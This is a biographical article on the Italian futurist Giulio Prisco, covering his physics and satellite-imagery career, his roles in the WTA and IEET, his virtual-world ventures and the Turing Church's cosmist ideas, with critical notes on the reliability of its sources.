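# Giulio Prisco: physicist, European space official, transhumanist organiser and founder of the Turing Church

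## What did Prisco do before he became a full-time futurist?

Giulio Prisco, born in Naples in 1957, is an Italian futurist who writes about spaceflight and artificial intelligence. He spent about twenty years as a physicist, software specialist and manager in European public institutions. He helped to run several transhumanist organisations before founding the Turing Church, an online group and newsletter on the meeting of science and religion. *Turing Church Timeline*, a 2019 reference profile from the World Religions and Spirituality Project, describes the group as a branch of the transhumanist movement or one of its successors.

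Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Cosmism, which has Russian roots, is the view that humanity's purpose is to spread into space and, in some versions, to defeat death and resurrect the dead. Prisco holds the strong version, and writes in *Giulio Prisco*, a short self-description on #IAmTranshuman, that future humans will remake the universe and resurrect "those who died in the past". He was still promoting these ideas in 2024, when he announced an online colloquium on optimistic futurisms, including Russian and modern cosmism, in *and the moon be still as bright*, an issue of his Turing Church newsletter.

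Two proposed technologies, mind uploading and cryonics, come up often in his work. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Cryonics means preserving a dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona offers this service. Both technologies depend on keeping the fine detail of the brain that holds memory and personality. The World Religions and Spirituality Project notes that transhumanists have long argued over whether freezing destroys that detail.

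The first half of Prisco's working life was technical and, for its last twelve years, tied to European defence. The fullest outline is *Giulio Prisco*, his advisory board page at the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies. According to this page, he took his degree in 1983, started at CERN in 1984, moved to the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1988, and left it in 1993 for the European Union Satellite Centre, where he stayed until 2005. Board members usually send in such texts themselves, so the dates very probably come from Prisco himself, but they fit the history of the institutions.

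### Naples and CERN

Prisco took his degree in theoretical and computational physics at the University of Naples Federico II. According to me.sh's *Giulio Prisco*, his early work concerned free electron lasers and electron accelerators. (A free electron laser sends a beam of very fast electrons past a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and give off light as they do.)

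The me.sh profile is the only source for what Prisco did in most of his jobs, and it may be unreliable. It is unsigned and reads as if software had written it from a CV. At least one entry is misleading, as it lists Prisco as "the Director" of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank where he was one member of the board. The job titles below that come from me.sh are therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

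CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where physicists collide particles at nearly the speed of light and study what comes out. Prisco arrived a year after CERN teams announced the discovery of the W and Z particles, and left a year before the laboratory's next big machine, the Large Electron–Positron Collider, started up. If me.sh is right, he worked on real-time data acquisition for high-energy physics experiments. A detector turns each collision into a burst of electrical signals, and the bursts come too fast to store them all. The acquisition software is called "real-time" because it has to read the signals, select the collisions worth keeping and record them before the next ones arrive.

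The Lifeboat Foundation lists real-time software among his skills, which is consistent with the other text, though both may well be based on the same CV. Neither text includes the name of an experiment.

### ESA and the simulation of thin gases

European states jointly fund satellites, launchers and space probes through ESA. *Giulio Prisco*, an author page on the bookselling site AbeBooks, lists his job there as "space system analyst". The me.sh page lists it as "Principal Analyst" and describes work on data about the space environment, which is the radiation, charged particles, dust and traces of atmosphere that can damage a spacecraft or slow it down.

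Prisco co-authored "Parallelization of a Direct Simulation Monte Carlo (DSMC) code for fluid dynamics", which seems to come from his work at ESA. Only his Lifeboat Foundation biography lists the paper, without the other authors, a journal or a year. The link to ESA is therefore a guess from the subject, though a reasonable one, since the method deals with the kind of gas that a spacecraft flies through.

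Engineers normally treat air as a continuous fluid, with a pressure and a temperature at every point. This works because molecules in ordinary air collide constantly. At sea level a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. At the height of a low satellite it may travel kilometres, much further than the satellite's length, and the equations for a continuous fluid become inaccurate. Graeme Bird of the University of Sydney introduced an alternative in the early 1960s, according to NASA's *Information Technology*, and the aerospace and defence industries have used it ever since for design and analysing flight data.

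Bird's method follows a sample of molecules. A real gas has far too many to track, so the program keeps some thousands or millions of simulated ones, each standing for an enormous number of real molecules, and stores a position and a velocity for each. It then repeats a short cycle:

- It moves every molecule in a straight line for a tiny interval of time, and works out the rebound of any that hit a surface.
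- It sorts the molecules into the small cells of a grid, so that it knows which ones are near each other.
- Within each cell it picks pairs at random and makes them collide, with fast-approaching pairs more likely to be chosen. The new directions are random too, but the collision conserves energy and momentum.

The name "Monte Carlo", after the casino, refers to the random choices. No single simulated collision corresponds to a real one, but averages over many cycles show how dense and hot the gas is in each place and how hard it pushes on the vehicle. Typical uses include modelling how a capsule heats up on re-entry and how gas escaping from a satellite settles on its instruments.

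All this takes a great deal of computing, which is a reason to "parallelize" the code, or split it among many processors working at once. The obvious way is to give each processor its own region of space. But molecules keep crossing between regions, so the processors must keep exchanging data. Gas also piles up in front of a moving vehicle, which gives some processors far more work than others. Plimpton and Bartel (1994), in *Parallel Particle Simulations of Low-Density Fluid Flows*, worked on both problems on American machines with about a thousand processors. If Prisco's paper dates from his ESA years, he and his colleagues were working on the same question at about the same time or a little earlier, though the title doesn't show how far they got.

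### The Satellite Centre

In 1993 Prisco moved to the Western European Union (WEU) Satellite Centre, which was still being set up at Torrejón, an air base near Madrid. The WEU, a defence alliance of western European states, had decided in June 1991 to create the centre to interpret satellite images. The Gulf War prompted the decision. Valleix (1999) told the alliance's parliamentary assembly in *The WEU Satellite Centre* that Europeans had found that the United States had a near monopoly of information about the war.

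The Centre's experimental phase began in 1992, and its building opened officially on 28 April 1993. *The future of the WEU Satellite Centre in Torrejón* (López Henares, 1994), an earlier report to the same assembly, describes the Centre as Prisco would have found it. The budget for the whole experimental phase was capped at 38.25 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). A consortium of ten companies finished installing the equipment only in March 1994. The Centre owned no satellites. It obtained optical images from the French Spot and American Landsat satellites and radar images from ESA's ERS-1, and combined them with maps and other information from the ground.

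The Centre worked on request. A member state might want to check whether another country was keeping to an arms treaty, or to prepare for sending humanitarian aid. Staff wrote an analysis of the request and settled the details with the government concerned, and a committee of users ranked it against the other requests. The staff then gathered and interpreted the images and produced a dossier, which any other member state could ask to have copied. Demand was uneven at first. By late 1994 Spain, France and Portugal had not asked for anything, and López Henares complained that environmental tasks were "few and far between". He also worried that the Centre's temporary status was unsettling the staff. Ministers made the Centre permanent in 1995 and declared it operational in 1997.

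According to his me.sh profile, Prisco's title at the Centre was "Head of Research and Geomatics Division" (geomatics is the collection and handling of geographic data), and he worked on image processing and partly automated analysis. Valleix, a separate source, describes a Research Division at the Centre that was developing ways to merge optical and radar images, tools to help with automatic analysis, and geographic information systems, which are databases that tie every item to a place on the map. This supports the division's existence and closely matches the work listed in the profile, but the profile is the only source for Prisco's having run the division and for when he started.

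The date matters because 1999 was an important year for the division. In the first half of the year, the Centre put about 80% of its resources into watching Kosovo and produced 63 reports, 22 of them from images taken by Helios, a military satellite belonging to France, Italy and Spain. It also built a geographic information system of the whole region, which the EU, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe all used. If Prisco was already head of research, this was probably the most consequential work of his official career. The Centre had a modest budget of €8.7 million for 1999, and by Valleix's figures it spent at least a tenth of that, about €870,000, on developing new techniques.

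His other technical paper fits this setting. The Lifeboat Foundation lists it as "3D exploitation system for operational applications of Earth observation data", and again no other listing is known. Earth observation data are images and measurements of the ground from above. The usual way to measure height from them is to compare two pictures of the same spot taken from different angles. High ground shifts more between the two than low ground, so the size of the shift gives the height. A computer can then lay the picture over a model of the terrain and show an analyst a valley or an airfield from any side. "Operational" suggests a tool for analysts' daily use, and Valleix mentions three-dimensional images among the material that the Centre meant to buy next. Whether the system went into service is unknown.

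The Centre changed owners while Prisco worked there. EU leaders declared at Cologne in June 1999 that the Union needed the capacity to act on its own in a crisis, and a report by the Council presidency named a satellite centre among the resources this might require. The Union was taking over most of the WEU's work anyway, and the Centre became an EU agency on 1 January 2002. The job stayed much the same. According to *EUSC Building on Open Architecture*, an undated trade article in GIM International, the new agency started with its predecessor's equipment and know-how, then commissioned a new information system based on open standards to make it easier to exchange images and maps with other bodies.

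Little about Prisco's twelve years at the Satellite Centre is public, perhaps because its defence work kept it under greater secrecy than the EU's civilian research laboratories. Valleix remarked that he could learn more about the laboratories than about the Centre.

### Was he a senior manager at ESA?

Many introductions to Prisco describe him as a former manager at the European Space Agency (ESA). Danaylov (2012), in *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church*, the web page for a podcast interview, called him "a senior manager in the European Space Agency". The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Giulio Prisco* and the Lifeboat page both describe him as a "former manager", and the World Religions and Spirituality Project describes him as having held "a management position" there.

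Other biographies divide his career differently. *Giulio Prisco*, his author page at the space industry publication SpaceNews, describes him as a former ESA analyst and a former senior manager in "related European institutions". The AbeBooks text similarly describes him as an analyst at ESA, then a senior manager "in the public space sector". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Giulio Prisco* more vaguely calls him a "former manager in European Science and Technology Centers", and a second biography at the bottom of Danaylov's page uses nearly the same words.

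The analyst version is the better one. By the Lifeboat dates, Prisco spent five years at ESA and then twelve at the Satellite Centre, so he would more naturally have held the senior post at the Centre. The Centre was also never part of ESA. In 1994 López Henares was still urging the WEU to "establish relations with the European Space Agency", which would have made no sense if the Centre were an ESA department. The popular label probably arose when someone shortened "analyst at ESA, then senior manager at the Satellite Centre" and kept the famous name with the grander title. That may have been Prisco himself, since he presumably wrote the Lifeboat text. Plain "manager" may not be wrong, because a principal analyst can also have people working under him, but none of the more detailed accounts support "senior manager" at ESA.

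These biographies do not explain why he left in 2005. He was 47 or 48 and, by his own account on #IAmTranshuman, had been a transhumanist since the late 1990s, when he joined the Extropians mailing list, an early online meeting place for the movement. In 2002, while still an official at Torrejón, he joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association. He later founded metafuturing, a consulting company in Madrid.

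## What did he do in the transhumanist organisations?

Over almost twenty years, Prisco sat on the boards of two transhumanist organisations, the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He ran the WTA for a time from November 2006, when its annual budget was smaller than an ordinary salary. He left the IEET in protest in 2021. He also helped to start transhumanist groups in Spain and Italy.

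### How the WTA and the IEET differed

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the WTA in 1998 as a membership body. Members formed local chapters, met at TransVision conferences and elected the board. James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the WTA from 2004 to 2006, wrote in IEET's *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009) that it had room for progressives, libertarians, conservatives and people with no interest in politics, and excluded only advocates of racialism, totalitarianism or authoritarianism. Some libertarians didn't believe this and accused Hughes of trying to make the WTA socialist. One critic briefly tried to start a rival body.

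Bostrom and Hughes founded the IEET in 2004, partly to get away from such fights. It was a think tank that held conferences and published articles instead of recruiting a mass membership. In *A New Focus for the IEET* (IEET, 2016), a letter to supporters, Hughes recalled that the aim was a left-of-centre policy institute working alongside the WTA. People at the IEET broadly agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods. The founders left "transhumanism" out of the name so that outside intellectuals could take part without sharing the movement's stigma. They called their position "technoprogressive", meaning that new technologies can free people if governments regulate them well and everyone has access to them.

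In practice the two organisations drew on the same small group of people. For a while Hughes was executive director of both, and Prisco was on both boards.

The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives 2002 as the year Prisco joined the WTA's board. Hughes wrote in 2006 that Prisco had belonged to the board's leadership "since its inception". The IEET (2010), in a notice about board changes, dated the board's founding to 2001, so the two accounts differ by only about a year. Hughes was praising a colleague and may have been rounding, so 2002 is the safer date. Prisco was vice chair by the autumn of 2006, but no known source gives the date he took the post.

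### The handover of November 2006

Hughes resigned as executive director in November 2006, and Prisco replaced him. *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), a blog post of 8 November, contains the statements both men wrote for the occasion.

Hughes said he stepped down because he had become increasingly interested in building up the IEET since 2005, and was running both organisations unpaid while also holding a paid job, writing, producing a radio show and raising a family. He stayed on the WTA's board as secretary.

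In his statement, Hughes also reported on his two and a half years in office. Active membership had doubled to around 3,800 people in more than a hundred countries. The WTA had held three global conferences and was planning a fourth, in Chicago in 2007. It had hired its first member of staff, Marcelo Rinesi, who looked after administration and data. He was open about what he hadn't managed to do. The website needed a professional redesign, there was no board of advisors, and nobody had organised the volunteers, written the leaflets or raised money systematically. The WTA had also yet to register with the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation. Hughes said that serving had been an honour despite "tumultuous arguments" on the board.

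Hughes recommended Prisco for his administrative experience, technical skill and political sense. He noted that Prisco spoke English, Spanish, Italian and Hungarian, and had taken the WTA into the virtual world Second Life. This was a colleague's farewell, not an independent assessment, but Prisco did have administrative experience, having left the Satellite Centre only the year before.

Much of Prisco's own short statement took up jobs from Hughes's list. He wanted more money, more volunteers and a few paid staff. He also wanted consultative status at the UN, which allows an outside organisation to attend certain meetings and submit statements. He wanted national chapters to take part in policy debates in their own countries, as he thought the Italians were already doing. He favoured global governance, but believed transhumanists had to work through nations because the world was still organised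 that way.

The part about marketing was more his own. He wrote that most transhumanists were comfortable with rational argument, but that every advertiser knew argument alone did not sell. He concluded that the movement needed clever marketing and a "sexy image". If companies could use advertising to sell disgusting drinks, he saw no reason not to use it for beautiful ideas.

He also wanted politics to be more like engineering, by which he meant "finding workable and flexible solutions to specific problems" within practical limits and a loose ethical framework such as basic human rights. He thought transhumanists could keep their own political preferences and still show that rational people can agree on solutions. This was sensible advice for members who had been fighting over socialism, but it assumes that people agree on what the problem is, and in the WTA's quarrels they often did not.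 Libertarians and social democrats, for example, disagree about whether the state should pay for a treatment at all, and engineering cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What came of his programme?

Seven weeks later, Prisco set out the plan in more detail in *Considerations on the development of the transhumanist movement* (2006), dated 31 December. He wrote that the WTA had slightly more than a hundred paying members and a yearly budget of under $20,000, which makes it look much smaller than it does in Hughes's report. Both men may have been right, since Hughes was counting "active" members, but in that case only about 3% of them were paying.

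Prisco found this very frustrating and compared the WTA with two other groups. The Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, had tens of thousands of paying members. He thought their message was close to the transhumanist one with some UFO nonsense added, and wondered whether the nonsense was what attracted people. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic enhancement, had almost a million dollars a year and ten full-time paid managers and staff.

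He wanted to put fundraising first because volunteers have to earn a living, so they can give a burst of creative work but not long, regular hours. Yet he guessed that about 90% of the workload was routine (answering letters, maintaining websites, following the news, finding donors) and therefore needed employees. He argued that donations would pay for staff, whose results would attract more donors, allowing the organisation to keep growing. His model was Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing whose projects had raised $8 million by offering donors well-defined goals with measurable results.

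The weak point was the first step, finding donors. Prisco estimated that for every hundred people who gave to fundamentalist or anti-technology groups, five to ten would give to transhumanists, but the only evidence he offered was that he knew some wealthy people who took the ideas seriously. He planned to start in Europe, with a new think tank that would probably be linked to the IEET and would raise money for the WTA, the national chapters and even a European cryonics centre. Its founders planned to register it as a non-profit in Milan in January 2007.

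No known source shows whether they did, or whether the WTA raised more money or gained its UN status under Prisco. A later candidate for the board listed the Chicago conference among the events she had attended, so it did take place, but the planning had begun under Hughes. The essay's closing pages mattered more for Prisco himself. There he argued that transhumanists should learn from religions, which offer an answer to death, and he admitted that this had "outraged some hard-core rationalists" on the mailing list.

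The end of his term is just as unclear. Agah's notes to a podcast interview of late 2021, *98*, describe him as "temporarily executive director", which suggests a short term. But the notes also repeat the doubtful claim that he was a senior manager at ESA, so they are weak evidence. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page still lists him as executive director of the WTA, a name the organisation has not used since 2008. The page also lists a book he published in 2021, so somebody has updated his publications but not his posts.

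He had left the board by January 2010. In its notice that month, the IEET named those of its people who were leaving the board of Humanity+, as the WTA was by then called, and those who were staying. Prisco, then an IEET director, is in neither group. He may have left in 2008, around the time of the name change, but nothing confirms this.

### The IEET seat and the 2021 resignation

Prisco was on the IEET's board from its founding year, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, and he soon began speaking for its ideas. The slides for *Tecnologia y Transhumanidad*, a talk he gave in Madrid in October 2005, carry the institute's copyright notice and open with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's attack on transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea. Prisco enjoyed the attack, and in his December 2006 essay he called Fukuyama's description of a movement to free humanity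 from its biological limits one of the best definitions available.

Apart from such talks and his articles on the institute's website, there is little public record of what he did as a director. His interests and the institute's seem to have diverged. One of its five original programmes, Cyborg Buddha, dealt with the effects of brain technology on moral and spiritual life, which was close to Prisco's subject. When the magazine Motherboard interviewed him about the Turing Church, the institute filed its notice, *Giulio Prisco and Micah Redding interviewed in Motherboard* (2015), under Cyborg Buddha. Less than a year later, Hughes proposed dropping all five programmes as main concerns. He wrote that they had suited an institute with millions of dollars, while the IEET was "scraping by" on a few tens of thousands a year. Cyborg Buddha had also never been very popular with readers.

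Hughes wanted the institute to build an openly technoprogressive political movement instead. He warned that some supporters might be uncomfortable with this, and argued that attempts to be "beyond Left and Right" always end up somewhere on the political map. His argument is hard to reconcile with Prisco's hope of treating politics as engineering, but Prisco remained on the board for another five years. In that time the institute became more academic. According to IEET's *2023 Progress Report 2024 Plans* (2024), donations in 2020 paid for a two-year research fellowship on the future of work, held with the University of Massachusetts Boston.

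Prisco resigned in late 2021 and announced it on his own website. He later wrote in *Futurist spaceflight meditations*, a Turing Church newsletter from early December of that year, that he had left "in protest against a Board decision" that the institute had not made public and probably never would. He did not feel free to say much more, but he described himself as old-fashioned enough to believe in "innocent until proven guilty", and insisted that he was "totally right" in this case and that anyone could easily verify it.

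The phrase about innocence suggests that the board had acted on an accusation against somebody. Prisco did not say who was accused or of what, so an outsider cannot verify whether he was right. The IEET is not known to have replied publicly. In the newsletter, Prisco did not connect the resignation with the institute's political turn.

### Spain and Italy

Prisco founded a Spanish transhumanist group called FASTRA in Madrid. The only source for this is the Lifeboat Foundation page, which gives no date and doesn't describe what the group did.

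Much more is on record about the Associazione Italiana Transumanisti (AIT), the Italian Transhumanist Association. Hughes wrote that a group including Prisco and the sociologist Riccardo Campa founded it in 2005. Other texts, including the AIT's speaker list *Transumanisti Transvision Ottobre 2010 SPEAKERS anteprima* (2010), credit Campa alone.

The evidence is against the claim in some biographies that Prisco was the association's president. Campa (2008) signed the association's manifesto as president that February, thanking Prisco among the members who had contributed ideas and amendments, and a speaker list from July 2010 still names Campa as president. Agah's notes from 2021 describe Prisco as a board member. He could have been president in some other year, but no good source shows that he was.

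At the end of 2006 Prisco had high hopes for transhumanism in Italy. Attacks by the Catholic Church had made it a political subject there, and a documentary on the national channel RAI 3 had brought it publicity. He thought transhumanists could form groups inside most of the political parties, and that the movement should "export the model" to other countries.

The Italian association then split over politics. The dispute was over Stefano Vaj, a lawyer who became its national secretary. About twenty-five years earlier he had directed the Italian branch of GRECE, which Hughes describes as a far-right intellectual group. Fabio Albertario, a libertarian and political opponent of Campa and Prisco, accused Vaj of promoting a far-right kind of transhumanism and left with about half a dozen people to form the Italian Transhumanist Network. Vaj denied the accusation and said he had been an outspoken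 critic of fascist policies. He also pointed to the manifesto, which he had helped to write and the association's national board had approved unanimously.

Hughes took Vaj's side, with some regret about his past, and judged that the right was not infiltrating the association, most of whose activists were on the left. But Hughes was hardly neutral, as Campa was a fellow of his institute, Prisco was one of its directors, and Albertario had been among his fiercest critics in the WTA. Hughes places Prisco in Campa's camp but reports nothing Prisco said about Vaj.

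### TransVision 2010

Prisco's largest project for the movement was probably TransVision 2010, a conference at the Hotel dei Cavalieri in Milan from 22 to 24 October. The WTA had organised most earlier TransVisions, but this one was independent. In his 1 July announcement, *TransVision 2010, October 22-24 in Milan* (2010), Prisco thanked the Humanity+ board for letting him and his colleagues use the name.

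That announcement named the AIT as the organiser, with help from various activists and an advisory board. By October, Prisco was named as the organiser instead. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Lincoln Cannon to Present on Transfigurism at TransVision 2010* (2010) describes the event as organised by Prisco "with the collaboration of" the Italian association, and *Transvision 2010*, a web page advertising the conference, has the same wording. Both probably copied it from the conference's publicity. Fight Aging!'s *First Videos From TransVision 2010* (2010), a notice on a website about longevity research, also calls him the organiser. Most likely, the association lent its name and people while Prisco did most of the organising.

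Prisco reviewed his own conference in *Transhumanist Science, Futurist Art, Telepresence and Cosmic Visions of the Future* (2010), a report for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website. He counted over 40 talks in three days and called the event an "entertaining tour de force". The advertised speakers included de Grey and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then chair of Humanity+, so the two organisations were evidently on good terms.

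Some speakers addressed the Milan event through Teleplace, an online meeting program that people at home could also use to watch. Lincoln Cannon of the Mormon Transhumanist Association was due to speak remotely at 6 p.m. Milan time on how Mormonism and transhumanism fit together.

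## How did his work in virtual worlds lead to the Turing Church?

After leaving the Satellite Centre, Prisco made his living from virtual worlds, shared online 3D spaces that people enter as figures called avatars. He both used and sold one of these, Teleplace. He also met other transhumanists in virtual worlds to discuss whether science could serve the purposes of religion, and the Turing Church grew out of those meetings.

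### Selling virtual worlds

Prisco's company in Madrid was metafuturing S.L., a Spanish limited company. The only known source for his role as its chief executive is the me.sh profile, which is unreliable. The profile lists the company's business as IT consulting, e-learning and virtual reality.

*Telepresence Education for a Smarter World* (Prisco and Riccardi, 2010) describes much the same work without naming the company. J. Simone Riccardi was an architect who taught design in virtual worlds. He and Prisco had been helping institutions set up educational projects since 2006, at first in Second Life, where users make their own buildings, objects and avatars. Some projects simulated real machinery for trainees. Their clients included universities and a few global companies that wanted a virtual campus for staff meetings. Their best-known client was the Instituto Cervantes, which promotes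 Spanish abroad and used Second Life for language learning and cultural presentations.

Prisco also directed a virtual reconstruction of the Basilica of Saint Francis in Assisi and part of the surrounding town. His team worked from satellite images, detailed plans and hundreds of photographs. People gathered in the basilica for a while and the press often covered it, but the project was later abandoned, as he recalled in his IEET book review *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci* (Prisco, 2014).

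He wrote in the same review that he made "a decent living" from virtual worlds between 2006 and 2009, until the media killed Second Life. A contributor to the Spanish magazine Telos, who worked with him on Second Life projects for museums, recalled that the projects were hard to sell and the whole experience was "muy frustrante" (very frustrating).

The press was probably not the only cause. Prisco and Riccardi themselves wrote that Second Life's reputation for pornography and gambling could put off institutions. It was also an awkward place for staff meetings because many established users guarded their anonymity and had objected when voice chat arrived in 2007.

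Teleplace suited business customers better. Prisco found it while consulting for an educational foundation, and by March 2010 he was distributing it in several European countries, according to Prisco (2010), *Teleplace Open House webinar, March 10 2010*. Most users chose a plain geometric avatar with their live webcam video on its face. Each person's cursor matched the colour of their avatar, so everyone could see who was pointing at what. People could edit office documents together and record the session.

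Prisco had used Teleplace mostly for meetings of five to ten people. He attended the March demonstration to see whether Teleplace could handle an audience of 50 to 100. Moderators muted everyone and then let people speak when they raised a hand, and he left convinced that it would work for a group that large.

### teleXLR8, an "online open TED"

Less than six weeks later, Prisco used Teleplace to open teleXLR8 (pronounced "tele-accelerate"), a programme of public talks on science and technology. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the first talk on 18 April 2010. He discussed the idea that a mind is a network of simpler parts, some of which people might one day move from the brain into software. By Prisco's account, several participants, including Sandberg, had trouble with their internet connections. Prisco published the recording unedited.

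Other groups used the space too. ASIM, a community interested in running minds on something other than a brain, scheduled its first workshop there for 5 June. In October about thirty people came to hear Max Hodak speak on connecting brains to machines.

Prisco planned to charge $15 a month for membership, or $10 a month for people who paid for a year (Prisco 2010, *teleXLR8 on Hypergrid Business as "online TED", Teleplace talk on BCI*). The comparison with TED, the conference series famous for its short online talks, came from *TeleXLR8 wants to be the "TED" for virtual worlds*, an article in the trade publication Hypergrid Business. This was a fair description of the ambition, but an audience of thirty was far smaller than TED's.

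Prisco believed that online meetings would solve the main problem with conferences, which is the time and money needed to attend. At his own three-day TransVision conference in Milan, for example, Prisco (2010) counted about 65 people and was disappointed. About thirty more took part through Teleplace. On the second afternoon, the hotel's internet connection failed twenty minutes into a remote talk by the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, and the online audience continued without the people in Milan.

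By November 2011, teleXLR8 had moved to OpenQwaq, an open-source relative of Teleplace (Prisco, 2011). According to the me.sh profile, Prisco ran an online telepresence community, presumably teleXLR8, from 2010 to 2015. No known source explains why it stopped or gives the number of people who paid.

### The religious idea before the Turing Church

Prisco was interested in religion before he started his business. In 2004, while still at the Satellite Centre, he wrote an essay called "Engineering Transcendence". Digital Podcast summarises his position in that essay and later writings as a "third way" that combines the aims of religion with the means of science.

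The critic and rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico thought this combination was the problem. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007), he argued that believing technology will make people god-like is "fundamentally undemocratic". He thought futurists had recast the all-knowing, all-powerful God of theology as technological promises of superintelligence, unlimited abundance and endless life. In his view, these promises appealed to the fear of death, drew people into cult-like movements and distracted the public from real decisions about technology.

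Prisco replied that November with a "Defense of Superlativity", which Carrico quoted at length and attacked on the IEET website. Prisco's argument went roughly like this:

- Nothing is supernatural, so bodies and minds are machines that science can in principle understand and copy.
- A person is the information in their brain.
- It should therefore be possible to move a person to a longer-lasting machine, perhaps by the end of this century or in the next.
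- Cryonics offers some chance of surviving until then, and any chance is better than none. (Prisco had signed up for it himself.)

Carrico objected to each step. He argued that a living body can obey the laws of nature without being a machine, because machines are designed. He also argued that information always exists in some physical form, so it isn't clear what "moving" a self out of its body would mean. Finally, he said that the absence of a soul doesn't show that anyone can revive a frozen brain. This last objection seems right. Prisco's argument removes one reason for thinking cryonics impossible, but it leaves open whether freezing preserves what matters.

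### The Order of Cosmic Engineers

In his next project, Prisco addressed the religious question directly. In May 2008 he attended a scientific conference inside the online fantasy game World of Warcraft. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, had organised it with the writer John Bohannon. To his surprise, Prisco got hooked on the game, where his main character was a priest called Eschatoon.

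In June he and Bainbridge used the game to launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers. According to a World Religions and Spirituality Project profile by Bainbridge, himself a founder of the Order, Prisco announced the group at a conference in Second Life on 4 and 5 June, and its first large meeting took place on 14 June in Silvermoon, a city in World of Warcraft. The other founders included Ben Goertzel, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Martine Rothblatt, a biotechnology entrepreneur who also led Terasem, a transhumanist organisation.

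The second meeting took place on 20 July at Terasem's amphitheatre in Second Life. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Awaken The Universe* (2008) had advertised it as a talk by another founder, Philippe Van Nedervelde. Van Nedervelde (2008) called the Order an "unreligion", meaning a group that addresses the big questions of existence and keeps the social life and ethical insights of religions without their harmful features. The Order's prospectus began with building a community and homes in virtual worlds, moved on to uploading minds, and ended with creating new universes.

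The prospectus also stated that members did not want to believe anything on faith, but wanted to find things out and build what was missing. This may not have been written as a reply to Carrico, but it answers the charge of blind faith reasonably well, since a group that treats its hopes as engineering projects can drop those that fail. But Carrico's main complaint was political. He thought that dreams of escaping human limits draw attention away from present problems, and they can do that whether or not people hold them on faith.

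The Order's next public statement rather supported him on this point. IEET's *Cosmic Engineers Defend Transhumanism's Radicalism* accepts that transhumanists have duties as citizens, but adds that these are not what transhumanism is about and that other organisations exist for such work. The philosopher Russell Blackford, an IEET fellow, responded in *On the Yes! statement by the Order of Cosmic Engineers*. He called the Order's governing body a "who's who" of transhumanist thinkers, yet had known almost nothing about it until that day.

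The Order faded within about two years. Prisco later blamed the founders' failure to agree on its core ideas, and concluded that "fast design-by-committee doesn't work for new religions". The phrase suggests that he had come to see the unreligion as a religion.

### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The Order's most lasting product was a list that Prisco posted to its mailing list. Goertzel edited and extended it in 2009, and the next year it became the preface to his book *A Cosmist Manifesto*, where he credits Prisco with the first draft and most of the ideas.

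According to the list, humans will merge with technology, build sentient AI, upload their minds and spread to the stars. Some uploaded people will live in virtual worlds, and the line between those worlds and the physical one will disappear. "Spacetime engineering" will then deliver most of what religions promise, including the resurrection of the dead by "copying them to the future". Intelligent life will eventually steer the whole cosmos. The remaining convictions are predictions of abundance, new ethical systems and better forms of experience.

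Prisco added that "will" expressed intention, not inevitability. This reading makes the list more modest, but it doesn't fit every item. For example, the conviction that humans will meet and merge with other species in space depends on whether such species exist.

The list reached readers outside the Order. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (2010), Lincoln Cannon compared it point by point with his own views as a Mormon transhumanist.

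### What did the Turing Church teach?

Prisco presented the Turing Church by video link to a conference at the University of Utah on 1 October 2010, three weeks before TransVision. He said that people turn to religion because they are afraid of death and want to see the people they have lost, but that transhumanists addressed only the fear of death. When he talked to people about living forever, they often asked why they should want to when their mother was dead. He concluded that a successful religion had to offer resurrection as well as immortality.

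In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, according to the transcript, Prisco then asked whether transhumanism was a religion and answered "yes, it is". He meant this loosely, since transhumanism had no supernatural beliefs but could replace religion by offering many of the same benefits. He was conceding about half of Carrico's case, but by then the two men were no longer discussing it. Later that month Prisco called Carrico an idiot on his blog and advised Goertzel to ignore him.

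The name Turing Church comes from the Church–Turing thesis in mathematics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined exactly what it means to calculate something by following fixed rules step by step. Their definitions looked very different but covered the same problems. The thesis is that they cover everything any such procedure can calculate, so one simple kind of machine, given enough time and memory, can calculate anything that any other machine can. Prisco explained it to his audience as the idea that what one computer can do, another can do too.

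He added that brains are machines and minds are programs, which would mean that a mind could run on something other than a brain. Most of the argument depends on this claim, because the Church–Turing thesis is about calculation and doesn't show that the mind is a form of calculation. Prisco admitted that the comparison with computers was too simple, but thought it basically sound.

The Turing Church's gods are products of nature or engineering. Its website predicted that people would "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods". The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that alien civilisations might be god-like beyond anything theologians had imagined, but would not be gods in the sense that matters because they would still have evolved. Prisco said he completely agreed, and used the passage to support a transhumanist religion.

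Prisco suggested several ways to bring back the dead. If the world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it could copy a dying person into another one. If tiny wormholes connect every point in space and time, an idea he took from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke and Stephen Baxter, future scientists could read a person's mind from the past. A more modest method was to rebuild people from their records. Prisco had publicly given Google permission to open his Gmail account in fifty years and use it to recreate him, which he called half a joke. Later, in *How to Bring Eduardo Back to Life*, he doubted that such records could ever be enough and mentioned that he had often argued about it with colleagues.

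Prisco called resurrection a hope and not a certainty, but he also called it "scientifically founded", which is too generous. He argued that uploading is an engineering problem because it breaks no law of nature, but nobody knows whether reading minds from the past would break one.

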